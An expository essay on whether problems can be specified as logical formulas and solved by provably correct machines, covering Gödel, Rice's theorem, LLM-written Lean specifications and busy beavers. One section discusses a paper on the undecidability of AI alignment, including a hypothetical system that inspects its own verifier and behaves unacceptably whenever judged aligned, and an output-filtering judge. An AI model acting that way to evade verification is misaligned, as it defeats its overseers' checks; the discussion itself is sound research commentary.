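John Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine is an adequate model of the mind. He started from Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system containing elementary arithmetic leaves some true arithmetical sentence, G, unproved. A machine that proves theorems corresponds to a formal system, so if it is consistent, it too has a sentence G that it cannot prove. Lucas held that we can nevertheless see that G is true. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and later suggested that the brain uses physical processes that no Turing machine can simulate.

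Hilary Putnam had already answered this argument in 1960. We can establish only that if the system is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove this conditional too. To assert G itself, we would have to know that the system is consistent, and we have no obvious way of knowing this for a system complicated enough to model a human mathematician.

*Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (Charlesworth, 2019) disputes the step of applying Gödel's theorem to people as well as formal systems. The theorem applies to human reasoning only if people never make mistakes and reason by formal rules alone, and experiments on human reasoning contradict both assumptions. In ordinary logic, a system that proves one contradiction can also prove every other statement, including 0 = 1, but people contradict themselves fairly often without coming to believe that 0 = 1.

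Lucas thought that people differ from an inconsistent machine because they withdraw a contradiction when they notice it, but a program can also withdraw its earlier conclusions. Gödel's theorem is about systems whose theorems a machine can list without retracting any, and it need not apply to the conclusions such a program eventually settles on. The logician Solomon Feferman made the related complaint that the argument confuses what mathematicians can prove with how their minds work.

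If Lucas were right, people could solve problems that no machine could, and Kaiser's premise would be false. The original thesis would survive, because seeing that G is true takes insight, and an effective method cannot require insight. But most logicians reject Lucas's argument, and Gödel himself drew the weaker conclusion in 1951 that either no program can accurately simulate the human mind, or there are arithmetical truths that the mind can never master.

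A second argument from mathematics concerns how people make discoveries. Aaron Sloman asks what happens to the number of corners, edges and faces when a flat cut removes one corner of a solid with flat faces. Cutting a corner off a cube replaces it with three new corners and adds a triangular face, so the cube goes from 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces to 10, 15 and 7. If d edges meet at the corner, the solid gains d − 1 corners, d edges and one face. Most people find this by picturing the cut, and Sloman doubts that digital computers can reproduce this kind of thinking. Rapaport replies that computers only have to reach the same results by some computable means. If he is right, Sloman's argument is about the procedure and leaves Kaiser's premise intact.

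### Rules of thumb

People often use methods that sometimes fail. Suppose a courier has to visit three villages on a straight road and return home, and she always drives to the nearest unvisited village. The villages are 1 km east, 2 km west and 5 km east of her home. She drives 1 km to the first, 3 km back past home to the second, 7 km to the third and 5 km home, a total of 16 km. Driving to the westernmost village, then to the easternmost, visiting the other on the way, and then home would take only 14 km.

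Her rule is still an effective method, and a Turing machine can follow it. Rapaport describes a rule of thumb as an algorithm for a different problem whose solution is good enough for the original one. The courier's rule correctly computes the route that always goes to the nearest village next, and that route is only sometimes the shortest. So Kaiser's premise holds for rules of thumb, but the specification has to change. It might require a route at most a quarter longer than the shortest, or a correct answer in a certain share of cases.

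### Answers that may always change

Some methods produce an answer and revise it when new evidence comes in, without ever indicating that the answer is final. E. Mark Gold and Putnam each developed a theory of such methods in 1965. A function is limit-computable if a machine can reach each of its values after finitely many revisions; the machine need not signal that a revision is the last.

For example, let f(n) be how many of the first n machines on the list of all machines stop when started on a blank tape. Suppose n = 4, the second machine stops after 3 steps, the fourth stops after 500, and the other two run forever. We run all four side by side and display how many have stopped so far.

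| Steps run | Number displayed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 |
| 3 to 499 | 1 |
| 500 onwards | 2 |

From step 500 on, the display shows the correct value, 2. But the 1 before it had also stayed unchanged for almost 500 steps, so somebody watching at step 1,000,000 still could not be sure that the 2 was final. No Turing machine computes f in the ordinary sense. If one did, we could find f(n), run the first n machines until that many had stopped, and conclude that the rest never would. This would solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape, which no Turing machine can solve.

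Burgin, in *The Rise and Fall of the Church-Turing Thesis*, argues that methods like this go beyond the thesis. He regards the requirement that an algorithm must stop when it gives a result as a prejudice that holds back the development of computers. But an ordinary Turing machine can carry out each step of the example. The number displayed after t steps is a computable function of n and t, but no ordinary Turing machine can compute the number on which the display eventually settles. The accelerating machine would find that number by completing all the steps and then reading the display.

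The example therefore changes which function is meant, and Kaiser's specification can change with it. Let Shows(x, n, t, y) mean that machine x, started on n, displays y after t steps. We can then require

∀n ∃T ∀t (if t ≥ T, then Shows(x, n, t, f(n))).

The requirement is that for every n, the machine always displays f(n) from some step T onward. This is easy to prove for the machine in the example, because the number it displays never falls and never exceeds n, so it changes at most n times. Kaiser could therefore have a machine and a proof that it is correct, while the person using it would still not know whether f(4) is 2.

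### Continuing interaction

A Turing machine gets its whole input at the start and receives nothing more while it computes. A driver cannot get all her input in advance, because what she sees next depends partly on how she has just turned the wheel. Peter Wegner and Dina Goldin used such cases to argue that interaction is more powerful than algorithms, and that Turing machines fail to represent much of what computers now do.

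Critics such as Michael Prasse and Peter Rittgen replied that the thesis concerns the calculation of functions, and that interactive systems are no counterexample to it. Suppose the driver has so far observed a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. Her next action is a function of this list,

action = g(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ),

and if g is computable, a machine can work out each action as the observations arrive. It only has to keep its tape from one exchange to the next. The idea is not new either, since Turing's 1936 paper mentions machines that stop at certain points and wait for an outside operator to make a choice.

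An interactive machine can produce an uncomputable sequence if it receives one as input. For example, a machine that copies its input will print the solution to the halting problem if someone feeds it that solution digit by digit. The machine only copies, so this is no reason to think it more powerful than a Turing machine.

Wegner and Goldin are right that a function from one input to one output describes driving poorly. Gurevich (2019), in *Unconstrained Church-Turing thesis cannot possibly be true*, points out that the notion of algorithm has changed dramatically since the 1930s, when the thesis covered only classical step-by-step algorithms that turn one string of symbols into another. In Kaiser's view, interaction changes the relevant function to one that maps the whole history to the next action. His chapter treats an agent in an unknown environment the same way, with the agent storing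 a growing list of events and actions.

### Skill that nobody can put into words

Šekrst and Skansi extend the thesis much as Kaiser does, from what is computable to what is solvable. They consider the objection that somebody might console a sad friend without following any procedure. They answer that solving a problem by accident doesn't count as a solution, just as winning the lottery is not a way to manage one's money. This covers lucky successes, but not the case of a person who consoles her friends well year after year and cannot say how.

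Hubert Dreyfus based his criticism of AI on skills of this kind. He argued that a beginner follows rules, but an expert driver or chess player responds to the whole situation without consulting any. If so, programmers cannot get the rules by asking the expert. The thesis doesn't help here, because it is about methods given as a finite list of exact instructions, and the expert cannot supply one.

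Rapaport replies that machine learning produces the kind of ability that Dreyfus thought computers could not have. When driving, Rapaport makes left turns without thinking, and he had to watch himself do it before he could teach his son. Programmers do not have to extract the rules for such a skill from an expert, because they can train an artificial neural network on many examples. The result is a long list of numbers and instructions for combining them with the input. A Turing machine can follow those instructions, even though neither the driver nor the programmers would recognise any of the numbers as a rule about turning left.

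Dreyfus took neural networks more seriously than programs made of explicit rules, but he doubted that a network would generalise from examples as people do unless it shared something of their bodies and needs. His doubt is about whether training will find the right machine, and it leaves open whether one exists. So practised skill removes Kaiser's justification for his premise without refuting the premise. For these methods, the premise depends on the physical thesis and on how well machines perform after training.

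## Stating a problem as a logical formula

Even if a Turing machine can replace any method, Kaiser still needs a way to specify which machines would solve a given problem. His second premise is that a first-order formula can do this. The underlying idea that a problem is a condition on something unknown is much older than his chapter.

### Problems as conditions

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing observed that many problems that call for initiative have the form "find a number n such that …". One of his examples is finding a way to calculate some function on a particular computer, to a given accuracy and within a given time. This amounts to finding a program, and since programs can be numbered, it also amounts to finding a number. Turing proposed assuming that every problem has this form until one turned up that obviously did not. He also described a machine that works through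 the deductions of a logical system until it proves a theorem that gives a solution, which is close to what Kaiser proposed almost sixty years later.

In *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (1956), John McCarthy called a problem well defined if there is a test for proposed solutions that confirms a correct one in a finite number of steps. He allowed two versions of the definition for incorrect solutions: either the test must also reject them in finitely many steps, or it may go on forever. In his *Commentary on "The Inversion …"* (1982), he recalled writing the paper in the summer of 1952 to clarify the meaning of "problem". *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) gives the same definition, with a test that a machine can carry out.

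The two versions differ for a problem such as finding a program that stops when started on a blank tape. If a candidate program stops, running it confirms that it is a solution, but if it doesn't, the test never ends. Casares (2014) uses the stricter version in *Problem Theory*. He defines a problem as a free variable with a condition on it, and calls the problem expressible only if a mechanical process can always determine whether the condition holds.

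Finding a program that sorts packs of every size is not a well-defined problem in either version. For any program p, we can write a second program that runs p for as many steps as there are cards in its pack. If p stops within those steps, the second program returns the wrong cards, and otherwise it sorts the pack correctly. The second program therefore sorts every pack exactly when p never stops. A test that could confirm every correct sorting program could then confirm that p never stops whenever that is true. Running this test alongside p would solve the halting problem.

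Kaiser removes this difficulty by requiring a proof, because a mechanical check can accept or reject a machine and its proof together in finitely many steps. His program search problem is therefore well defined even in McCarthy's stricter sense, though the search will miss any correct machine that cannot be proved correct.

### The specification of sorting

Suppose that each card bears a number, that numbers may repeat, and that a pack can have any size. Let len(y) be the length of a list y, y[i] the card in position i, and count(c, y) the number of times the card c occurs in y. Written out in full, the earlier specification of a sorting machine x is then

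∀s (if Pack(s), then ∃t ∃y (Out(x, s, t, y) ∧ Ordered(y) ∧ SameCards(s, y))),

where

Ordered(y) means ∀i (if 1 ≤ i and i < len(y), then y[i] ≤ y[i + 1]),

SameCards(s, y) means ∀c (count(c, s) = count(c, y)).

SameCards is easy to forget because people who ask for sorted cards assume that none will be lost. Without it, a machine that erases its tape and stops meets the specification, because an empty list has no neighbouring cards to be in the wrong order and so satisfies Ordered.

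Weaker repairs leave other loopholes. The table shows what several machines might return for the pack 5, 3, 5, 1 and which conditions each output meets.

| Output | In order | Same length | Same numbers occur | Same count of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | no | no |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 1, 3, 5 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 1, 1, 3, 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 1, 3, 5, 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

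Only the condition on counts excludes all four wrong outputs. It also leaves just one possible output for each pack, provided that no two different cards rank equally. If the order depends only on the number and the pack contains a five of hearts and a five of spades, the formula allows either to come first. Specifying which comes first requires another clause.

A formula can also require too much. If it used < instead of ≤, no machine could sort a pack with two fives as required. Replacing "if Pack(s), then …" with "Pack(s) and …" would be worse, because the formula would require every input to be a pack. Some inputs are not packs, so no machine could satisfy it.

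### Preferences and past experience

The simplest way to express Kaiser's preference for faster solutions is to add t ≤ B(n) to the specification, where B(n) is the longest acceptable time for n cards.

A formula that compares two machines also has to state whether it compares the worst case, the average or something else, because one machine may be better on some inputs and worse on others. For example, one way to sort cards is to take each in turn and move it left past the larger ones. For 52 cards this takes up to 1,326 comparisons, but only 51 if the pack is already in order. Another way is to split the pack in half, sort each half by this same method, and merge the results. That never takes more than 249 comparisons, but it takes well over 100 even for a pack in order.

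Past experience can take the form of examples. If someone wants the cards arranged "as before", the formula can list earlier packs s₁, …, s_k with their arrangements y₁, …, y_k, and require

∃t Out(x, s₁, t, y₁) ∧ … ∧ ∃t Out(x, s_k, t, y_k).

A machine that stores the k results in its table and does nothing useful with a new pack satisfies the formula so far. Limiting the length of the machine's description helps, because storing a thousand arrangements of 52 cards would normally take tens of thousands of symbols. A limit of 2,000 therefore forces the machine to use some regularity in the examples. Several short machines may still fit all the examples but give different results for the next pack. The limit expresses an assumption that the earlier arrangements followed a simple rule. Whoever writes the formula has to make this assumption, since the examples cannot justify it.

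### Does every problem have a formula?

Kaiser's claim that every problem has a formula depends on machines being able to check solutions. The last step of his argument is sound. If a machine V accepts exactly the correct solutions, then ∃t Out(V, x, t, "yes") is a specification.

The weak step is the assumption that V exists. The Church-Turing thesis provides a machine only where an effective method for checking solutions already exists, and the sorting program shows that a clear requirement may have no such method. This doesn't undermine Kaiser's conclusion, because logic can express requirements that no machine can check. The sorting formula is exact even though no machine recognises all and only the programs that satisfy it.

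Taken literally, the claim still fails for a fixed logical language. Turing machines and the language's formulas with one free variable can each be put in a numbered list, so we can define a condition that the nth machine meets exactly when it does not satisfy the nth formula. No formula on the list expresses this condition, because the nth formula gives the wrong result for the nth machine. But an agent is unlikely to face such a problem outside logic, and a richer language could express it. Problems that people cannot state exactly in any language are a more serious challenge to the claim.

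### Problems without an agreed test

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, regarded a problem as well structured only if it met several conditions, including a definite criterion for testing solutions and a practicable way to apply it. One of his main examples of an ill-structured problem is designing a house. The client has a budget and some wishes, but no list of conditions for testing whether a set of drawings is a solution. Many conditions emerge during the work, as the architect remembers things that houses need and the client reacts to sketches.

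Simon did not conclude that such problems need a special kind of thinking. An architect breaks the design into smaller problems, such as where to put the stairs, and each has clear enough conditions by the time somebody works on it. Simon thought that hardly any problems were well structured until people had formalised them for a problem solver. His account supports Kaiser to the extent that formulas can describe the smaller problems, but it also means that much of the difficulty lies in arriving at the formula, which Kaiser's model takes as given.

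The client's approval could serve as the test. If people are physical systems that a Turing machine can simulate, as Kaiser believes, then some machine C responds to drawings as the client would, and the specification is that C approves. But nobody can write out C's rule table, so nobody can prove that a design satisfies the formula. The client's standards may also change after the first drawings, so C would need the whole conversation as input. Even then, C's approval might not show that the client wants the design, because people approve designs they later regret.

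An architect can test a design by showing it to the client, without any formula, but Kaiser's model leaves out cases where nobody can prove a solution correct. His claim about every problem is therefore too strong even by his own account, unless "problem" means only what remains after someone has settled the requirements.

### The formula and the world

Even settled requirements can be wrong about the world. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith recalled that in 1960 an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack after its radar detected the rising moon. A proof that the program met its specification would not have prevented this if the specification did not account for the moon. Smith argued that such a proof relates two descriptions, the program and the specification. Both rest on a model of the world, and the proof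 cannot show that the model is accurate.

The formula for sorting cards is about strings of symbols. If a scanner reads a six as a nine, the machine may satisfy the formula and still leave the physical cards in the wrong order.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a related objection about the computer itself in *Program Verification* (1988). One can prove things about an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but the effects of a program running on a physical machine depend on circuits and electricity. Only observation can show that the circuits behave as the axioms assume, so Fetzer concluded that no proof could guarantee what a running program would do.

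His article angered many computer scientists, who replied that they had never promised such a guarantee. A proof shows that the program will meet its specification if the hardware works as described, much as an engineer's calculation shows that a bridge will stand if the steel has its stated strength. Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of proofs about programs, welcomed the specification as a firewall separating the question of whether a program meets it from the question of whether anyone would like such a program.

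These replies defend proofs, but they also concede Smith's point. Kaiser's proofs can show that a machine satisfies φ, but it takes observation and judgment to decide whether φ describes the cards, the moon or the client's wishes. An agent that finds its formula was wrong has to write another.

### Specifications written by language models

Researchers have recently measured how often formulas written by language models capture what people asked for. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adapts 161 tasks from HumanEval, a collection of short programming exercises. It uses Lean, a programming language in which one can also write specifications and proofs that a computer checks.

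For each task, people wrote a reference specification, which took about 25 minutes on average, and a colleague spent another 15 reviewing it. A model received only the English description and had to write its own specification, then prove it equivalent to the reference. It also had to write a program and prove that the program met the reference. Thakur and colleagues tried four models, two of them also with a separate proof-searching agent, and allowed ten minutes per task. Between 71% and 87% of the specifications were acceptable Lean code, but no system proved more than 3 of the 161 equivalent to the reference. The most any system completed from beginning to end was one task, adding two numbers.

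These scores are a poor measure of how well the models understood the tasks, because a model could write a good specification and then fail to find the proof. FVAPPS, an earlier collection in which a language model wrote the formal requirements, contains a clearer example of a bad specification. One task is to calculate the minimum cost of winning every vote in an election, given that some voters will follow others. The requirements are that the answer is never negative, never exceeds the total of the prices, and is zero in a few simple cases. Thakur and colleagues show that a program that always returns 0 provably meets them all, so the specification has the same fault as one that accepts an empty list as a sorted pack.

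Thakur and colleagues hoped that specifications written by people would avoid such faults. Ye, Yan and colleagues, who built the competing benchmark *VERINA* (2025), objected that CLEVER's scoring assumes the reference is correct and complete. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave CLEVER's 161 tasks to three newer systems that can use Lean's error messages to revise their work. When a system could not prove its specification equivalent to the reference, it had to state whether the proof was too hard for it, one of the specifications was wrong, or both were reasonable readings of the English. The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 references, and Thakur and colleagues accepted all 80 findings.

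| System | Specifications judged valid, of 161 | Proved equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 159 | 67 |
| Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 | 150 | 60 |
| OpenHands with Kimi K2.5 | 140 | 46 |

The figures count a task if any attempt succeeded, and Claude had an extra round in which it could offer up to four specifications for a task. The middle column is weaker evidence than the finding about the references, because the systems judged whether their own specifications were valid. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work, but the CLEVER team confirmed only the verdicts on its own references. The tasks had also been public before the newer models appeared, but recalling the references would not explain why the models rejected so many of them. GPT-5.4 and Kimi between them also found nearly all the flaws that Claude did.

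Many of the human errors were slips in notation. In 15 references, the writer joined a condition on the input to the rest of the formula with "and" instead of "if … then", as in the faulty version of Pack(s) above. One of these, for calculating remainders, requires every divisor to be positive, including 0, so no program can satisfy it. Another 12 lacked brackets, which changed their meaning. In 21 cases the formula described a different task. One specified the smallest prime in a list instead of the largest, and another described decoding messages with a cipher instead of encoding them. An empty output was enough to satisfy one reference, and a program could satisfy another while dropping repeated items because the formula didn't require the counts to match.

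Proving programs correct exposed only about half of these errors. In 34 tasks, Claude proved a program correct against the faulty formula. This was easiest where the formula required too little. Some of those programs may still do what the description specified, but the proofs do not establish that.

In 13 further tasks, the reference was sound, but the English allowed another reading. One description asks for a root of a polynomial, a number at which its value is zero. Every system required an exact root, while the reference accepted a number at which the polynomial's value is within a millionth of zero. The systems' reading was natural but impossible to satisfy, because the program had to return a fraction and x³ + 2 has a real root but no fraction as a root. Listing several readings seldom helped. Of the 290 alternative specifications Claude wrote for 105 tasks, only 15 matched the reference.

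A proof that two specifications are equivalent doesn't always show that they describe the same problem. In CLEVER, two specifications are equivalent if the programs that meet one for all inputs are exactly those that meet the other. This is automatically true if no program can meet either, whatever the specifications describe. Claude produced two such proofs. Sosso and colleagues recommend also requiring a program that satisfies each specification, which would exclude these cases.

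They also recommend testing formulas on many generated inputs before relying on them. An earlier study that did this flagged only 18 of CLEVER's specifications, while having systems write their own and compare them revealed 80. Both methods work best on short functions like these, where a reader can immediately recognise a wrong output. For a house or a radar station, someone would first have to think of the case that the formula gets wrong.

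## Properties that hold but cannot be proved

Kaiser's search misses any machine that satisfies the formula but cannot be proved to do so. He accepted this loss because no general procedure can determine which machines satisfy a given formula.

### Rice's theorem

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice showed in the early 1950s how general this limit is. A property of machines is behavioural if it depends only on which inputs a machine stops on and what it outputs for them, and non-trivial if some machines have it and others don't. Rice's theorem is that for any non-trivial behavioural property, no Turing machine can correctly determine for every machine whether it has the property.

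A Turing machine may add one to every number even though this cannot be proved. If a machine has fewer than ten states, however, this can always be proved by counting the states in its rule table.

The proof relies on the halting problem. Let E be a machine that never stops on any input, and suppose that E lacks the property. Choose a machine G that has it. Given a program p and an input w, we build a machine M that runs p on w, ignores the result, and then runs G on M's own input. If p stops on w, M computes the same function as G and so has the property. If p runs for ever, M never stops on any input, just like E, and so lacks the property. We could therefore use a test for the property to decide whether p stops on w. If E has the property, we choose a G that lacks it, and the same construction works with the answers reversed.

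Kaiser's formulas can also limit the number of steps a machine takes. Rice's theorem doesn't cover such limits, because two machines that compute the same function may differ in speed, but whether a machine keeps to a limit can still be undecidable. For example, a machine given an input of length n could run p for n steps, then exceed its time limit if p has stopped and halt otherwise. It keeps to the limit on every input exactly when p never stops.

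Asking for a proof avoids these difficulties because the search no longer has to classify every machine. To find a machine that adds one to a number, the search needs only one that provably does so, such as the six-row table. It can skip M and other machines whose behaviour depends on an unsolved halting question. A machine can check proofs, so it can list every machine that provably has the property, even though no machine can decide in every case whether a given machine has it.

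### The same reasoning applied to AI systems

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to whether an AI system does what its designers intend. They assume there is already a judge, a program that takes an input and the system's output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A system is aligned if its outputs pass for every input. No verifier can determine whether an arbitrary system is aligned. They give the example of a system that runs the verifier on its own code, then gives an unacceptable output if the result is "aligned" and an acceptable one if not.

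The proof sketch assumes that a system that never stops lacks the property. But such a system also never outputs anything unacceptable, so one could equally count it as aligned. The conclusion holds either way, because the construction also works in reverse.

Like Kaiser, Melo and colleagues respond by giving up on arbitrary programs. They would start from a few components that provably have the property and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it, which yields an unlimited number of aligned systems. They also propose a filter that runs the judge on each output and replaces any it rejects with a stock output it accepts. The filter works for any system that is certain to stop. However, it adds running time, its stock outputs may be less useful, and it depends entirely on the judge, which they consider the main practical difficulty.

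An ordinary neural network always stops because it performs a fixed number of calculations. If its input consists of L bits, one could in principle test all 2^L inputs. For a black-and-white picture of 32 by 32 pixels, L is 1,024 and the number of inputs has 309 digits. An agent that calls a language model in a loop may never stop, so Melo and colleagues propose a counter or a similar mechanism that forces the agent into a final state.

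They also claim that if we can be sure a system halts, its other properties become decidable. This is true if the input length has a fixed limit, as it does for the neural network, but not in general. For example, the sorting program that runs p for as many steps as there are cards halts on every pack, but a test of whether it always sorts correctly would solve the halting problem.

Finite memory does not remove the difficulty either. Melo and colleagues point out that checking one computer exhaustively would take a much larger one, which would itself need checking. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no procedure can determine for every first-order formula whether some finite structure makes it true. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) infers from this, in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, that no algorithm can certify safe behaviour across all finite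 hardware configurations. Somebody might still be able to prove a particular system safe on a particular computer, and Kaiser's search only needs proofs of that kind.

### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

The price of demanding proofs follows from two theorems that Gödel published in 1931. They apply to any formal system that has a computable set of axioms and contains elementary arithmetic. In their usual modern form, they are:

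1. If the system is consistent, there is an arithmetical sentence that it can neither prove nor refute.
2. If the system is consistent, it cannot prove the sentence that expresses its own consistency.

A version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem follows from the fact that the halting problem is unsolvable. Call a formal system sound if everything it proves about whole numbers and machines is true. Suppose a sound system could prove that a machine never stops whenever that is true. To find out whether a machine p stops, we could run p while searching for a proof that it doesn't. Eventually either p would stop or we would find the proof, so we could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So for any sound system, some machines never stop even though the system cannot prove it.

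ZFC is Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice. Let C be a machine that goes through all proofs from the axioms of ZFC and halts if it finds one that ends in 0 = 1. ZFC is consistent exactly when C runs forever. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if C does run forever, ZFC cannot prove that it does.

### A solution without a proof

Suppose the task is to print 1 if and only if ZFC is consistent. With Con standing for the sentence "ZFC is consistent", the specification is

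(∃t Out(x, 0, t, 1)) if and only if Con.

If ZFC is sound, it is consistent, because a false statement such as 0 = 1 has no proof. A machine that prints 1 and stops therefore solves the task. But suppose ZFC proved that some machine m satisfied the formula. Since ZFC is sound, m would satisfy it and so would print 1 after finitely many steps. ZFC could prove this too, because the run can be written out step by step. Together, the two proofs would give a proof of Con, which contradicts Gödel's second theorem. So ZFC does not prove the formula for any machine, and Kaiser's PSP0 would search forever even though a one-line program solves the task.

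Adding Con to the axioms would make the proof easy. But the enlarged system couldn't prove its own consistency, so we could construct a new task of the same kind for which it couldn't prove the required property.

A machine's lack of a proof matters much less if another machine does the same job and has one. Suppose we change the adding machine so that, given n, it first checks the first n proofs from ZFC. If one of them ends in 0 = 1, it outputs 0, and otherwise it outputs n + 1. If ZFC is consistent, this machine adds one to every number, but ZFC can't prove that it does, because this would amount to proving that no proof ends in 0 = 1. The original six-row machine computes the same function and has a short proof, so it doesn't matter that Kaiser's search would miss the modified machine.

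Incompleteness therefore harms the search only when no machine that meets the specification can be proved to meet it. This can happen even when the task is to compute a function with infinitely many inputs. We can list all the machines that ZFC proves to stop on every input, and define f(n) as one more than the nth machine's output on n. If ZFC is sound, f is computable, because we can find the nth machine, run it on n and add one. But a sound ZFC cannot prove that any machine computes f, because that machine would then be on the list, and f differs from every function on the list. The diagonal argument about the primitive recursive functions works the same way.

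### Busy beavers

Logicians constructed these examples to be unprovable. The busy beaver problem, which Tibor Radó invented in 1962, is a more natural case. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any machine with n states and two symbols takes before stopping when started on a blank tape, ignoring machines that never stop. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes how one could find it by listing these machines, simulating them, discarding those that show signs of never stopping, such as repeating the same loop, and seeing which of the others runs longest.

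No machine computes BB(n) for every n. If one did, we could run any n-state machine for BB(n) steps and know that it would never stop if it hadn't by then. But each BB(n) is a single number, so some machine prints it, though it is difficult to prove that the number is right.

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. For almost 35 years nobody could prove that no other five-state machine ran longer before stopping. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved it in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* by listing 181,385,789 machines and determining whether each one stops. They wrote the proof for Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, so their result has the form Kaiser asks for, an answer with a machine-checkable proof. According to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used the AI system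 Claude in July 2026 to translate the proof into Lean, except for two difficult machines whose proofs followed later that month.

The value for six states is still unknown. In May 2023 there were 1,458,704 machines for which nobody had determined whether they stop. BusyBeaverWiki lists 608 as of 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once. Progress sped up in September, largely because researchers used AI solvers more.

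Simulation alone cannot always show whether a machine stops. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists a six-state machine that stops only after more steps than a tower of 11,010,000 tens, each the exponent of the one below. Writing out its run would in principle prove that it stops, but nobody could finish. Researchers instead have to prove general rules about the machine's behaviour and use them to skip enormous numbers of steps.

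One of the unresolved machines, called Antihydra, in effect starts with 8 and keeps multiplying by 3/2, rounding down. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. The machine stops if there have ever been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Odd and even numbers seem to appear about equally often, so the machine almost certainly runs for ever, but nobody has proved it. A proof may still exist, since nobody has shown that the question cannot be settled in ZFC.

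For some larger machines, we know that ZFC cannot settle whether they stop. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gave the first explicit example, which had 7,910 states. Others soon found smaller ones, as this selection from BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* shows.

| States | Date | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Yedidia and Aaronson |
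| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

The first machine depends on a result by Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. The current record holder works like C, searching for a proof of 0 = 1 and stopping if it finds one. Its wiki entry links to a formal verification in Rocq (formerly Coq). The machine searches proofs that don't use the axiom of choice, but the axiom doesn't change which machines set theory can prove run for ever.

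If ZFC is sound, it cannot prove the value of BB(215). Suppose it proved that the value was b. One could then run the 215-state machine for b steps, see that it hadn't stopped, and conclude that it never would. This reasoning can be formalized in ZFC, so ZFC would prove its own consistency. Printing BB(215) is therefore another task for which a correct machine exists but ZFC cannot prove any machine correct. The same is true for every larger number of states. The smallest number of states for which it is true lies between 6 and 215, but nobody knows the exact value. Scott Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20.

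### Predictors that nobody can prove powerful

An agent can manage without knowing BB(215), but it needs to learn, and Kaiser regards learning as the core of intelligence. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, found a similar limit for programs that learn to predict. His predictors read the beginning of a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes no mistakes from some point on. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and a predictor's complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. Let Pₙ be the set of predictors that learn every sequence of complexity at most n.

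Such predictors exist for every n. Let h be the number of programs of length at most n that print digits forever. The predictor has h built in. After seeing k digits, it runs all programs of length at most n in parallel until h of them have each printed k + 1 digits. It then picks one of these whose first k digits match what it has seen, and predicts that program's next digit. Once k is large enough, the programs that print only finitely many digits stop before reaching k + 1, and those that generate other sequences no longer match. The complexity of this predictor is only slightly more than n.

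The complexity of a predictor in Pₙ can't be much less than n. For any predictor p, we can write a program that runs p and always prints the opposite of its guess, so p gets every digit of the sequence wrong. The sequence's complexity exceeds that of p by at most a fixed number of bits, c. If p belongs to Pₙ, it can fail this way only on a sequence of complexity greater than n, so the complexity of p must be greater than n − c.

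Let s be a program that searches the proofs of some formal system until it finds a proof that a particular predictor belongs to Pₙ, and then outputs that predictor. Only the number n in the text of s changes from one n to another. Suppose that the fixed part takes 900 bits and that c is 100. For n = 2,000, writing n takes about 20 more bits, so s has about 920 bits. But any predictor in P₂₀₀₀ has complexity greater than 1,900, so a program of 920 bits cannot output one. If the system is consistent, s never finds a proof. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of formal system and universal machine, this happens once n exceeds a number "in the order of 1000".

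A simpler equivalent can't help here, because above the threshold the system cannot prove that any specific predictor belongs to Pₙ. We know that the predictor with the right h belongs to Pₙ and that h is less than 2^(n+1), but we can't prove which value is right.

Legg extends the result to agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict what their actions will lead to. He concludes that developing very general prediction algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental. But he also proves that a single short predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the first n digits in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large enough n. For the first hundred digits, this allows more than 10^30 steps. An agent therefore needs the unprovable predictors only for sequences that are extraordinarily slow to compute. However, the short predictor is far too slow to use, and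 there is no guarantee that it will learn soon.

### Acting without a proof

Kaiser defends his demand for proofs by saying that an agent needs other methods anyway if it finds no solution or knows nothing about whether a candidate is correct, "not even in the probabilistic sense". This is reasonable for those cases, but an agent often has good evidence without a proof. Before 2024, researchers had reason to think that 47,176,870 was the right value for five states, and they now have reason to think that Antihydra never stops. Kaiser's search rejects such answers, even though his defense applies only when the agent has no solution or no evidence.

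The agent also can't tell whether a proof exists. If it has searched for a year without success, the proof may be one line longer than any it has tried, or there may be no proof. With every hard problem, the agent therefore has to decide when to give up, a question Kaiser left out of his model.

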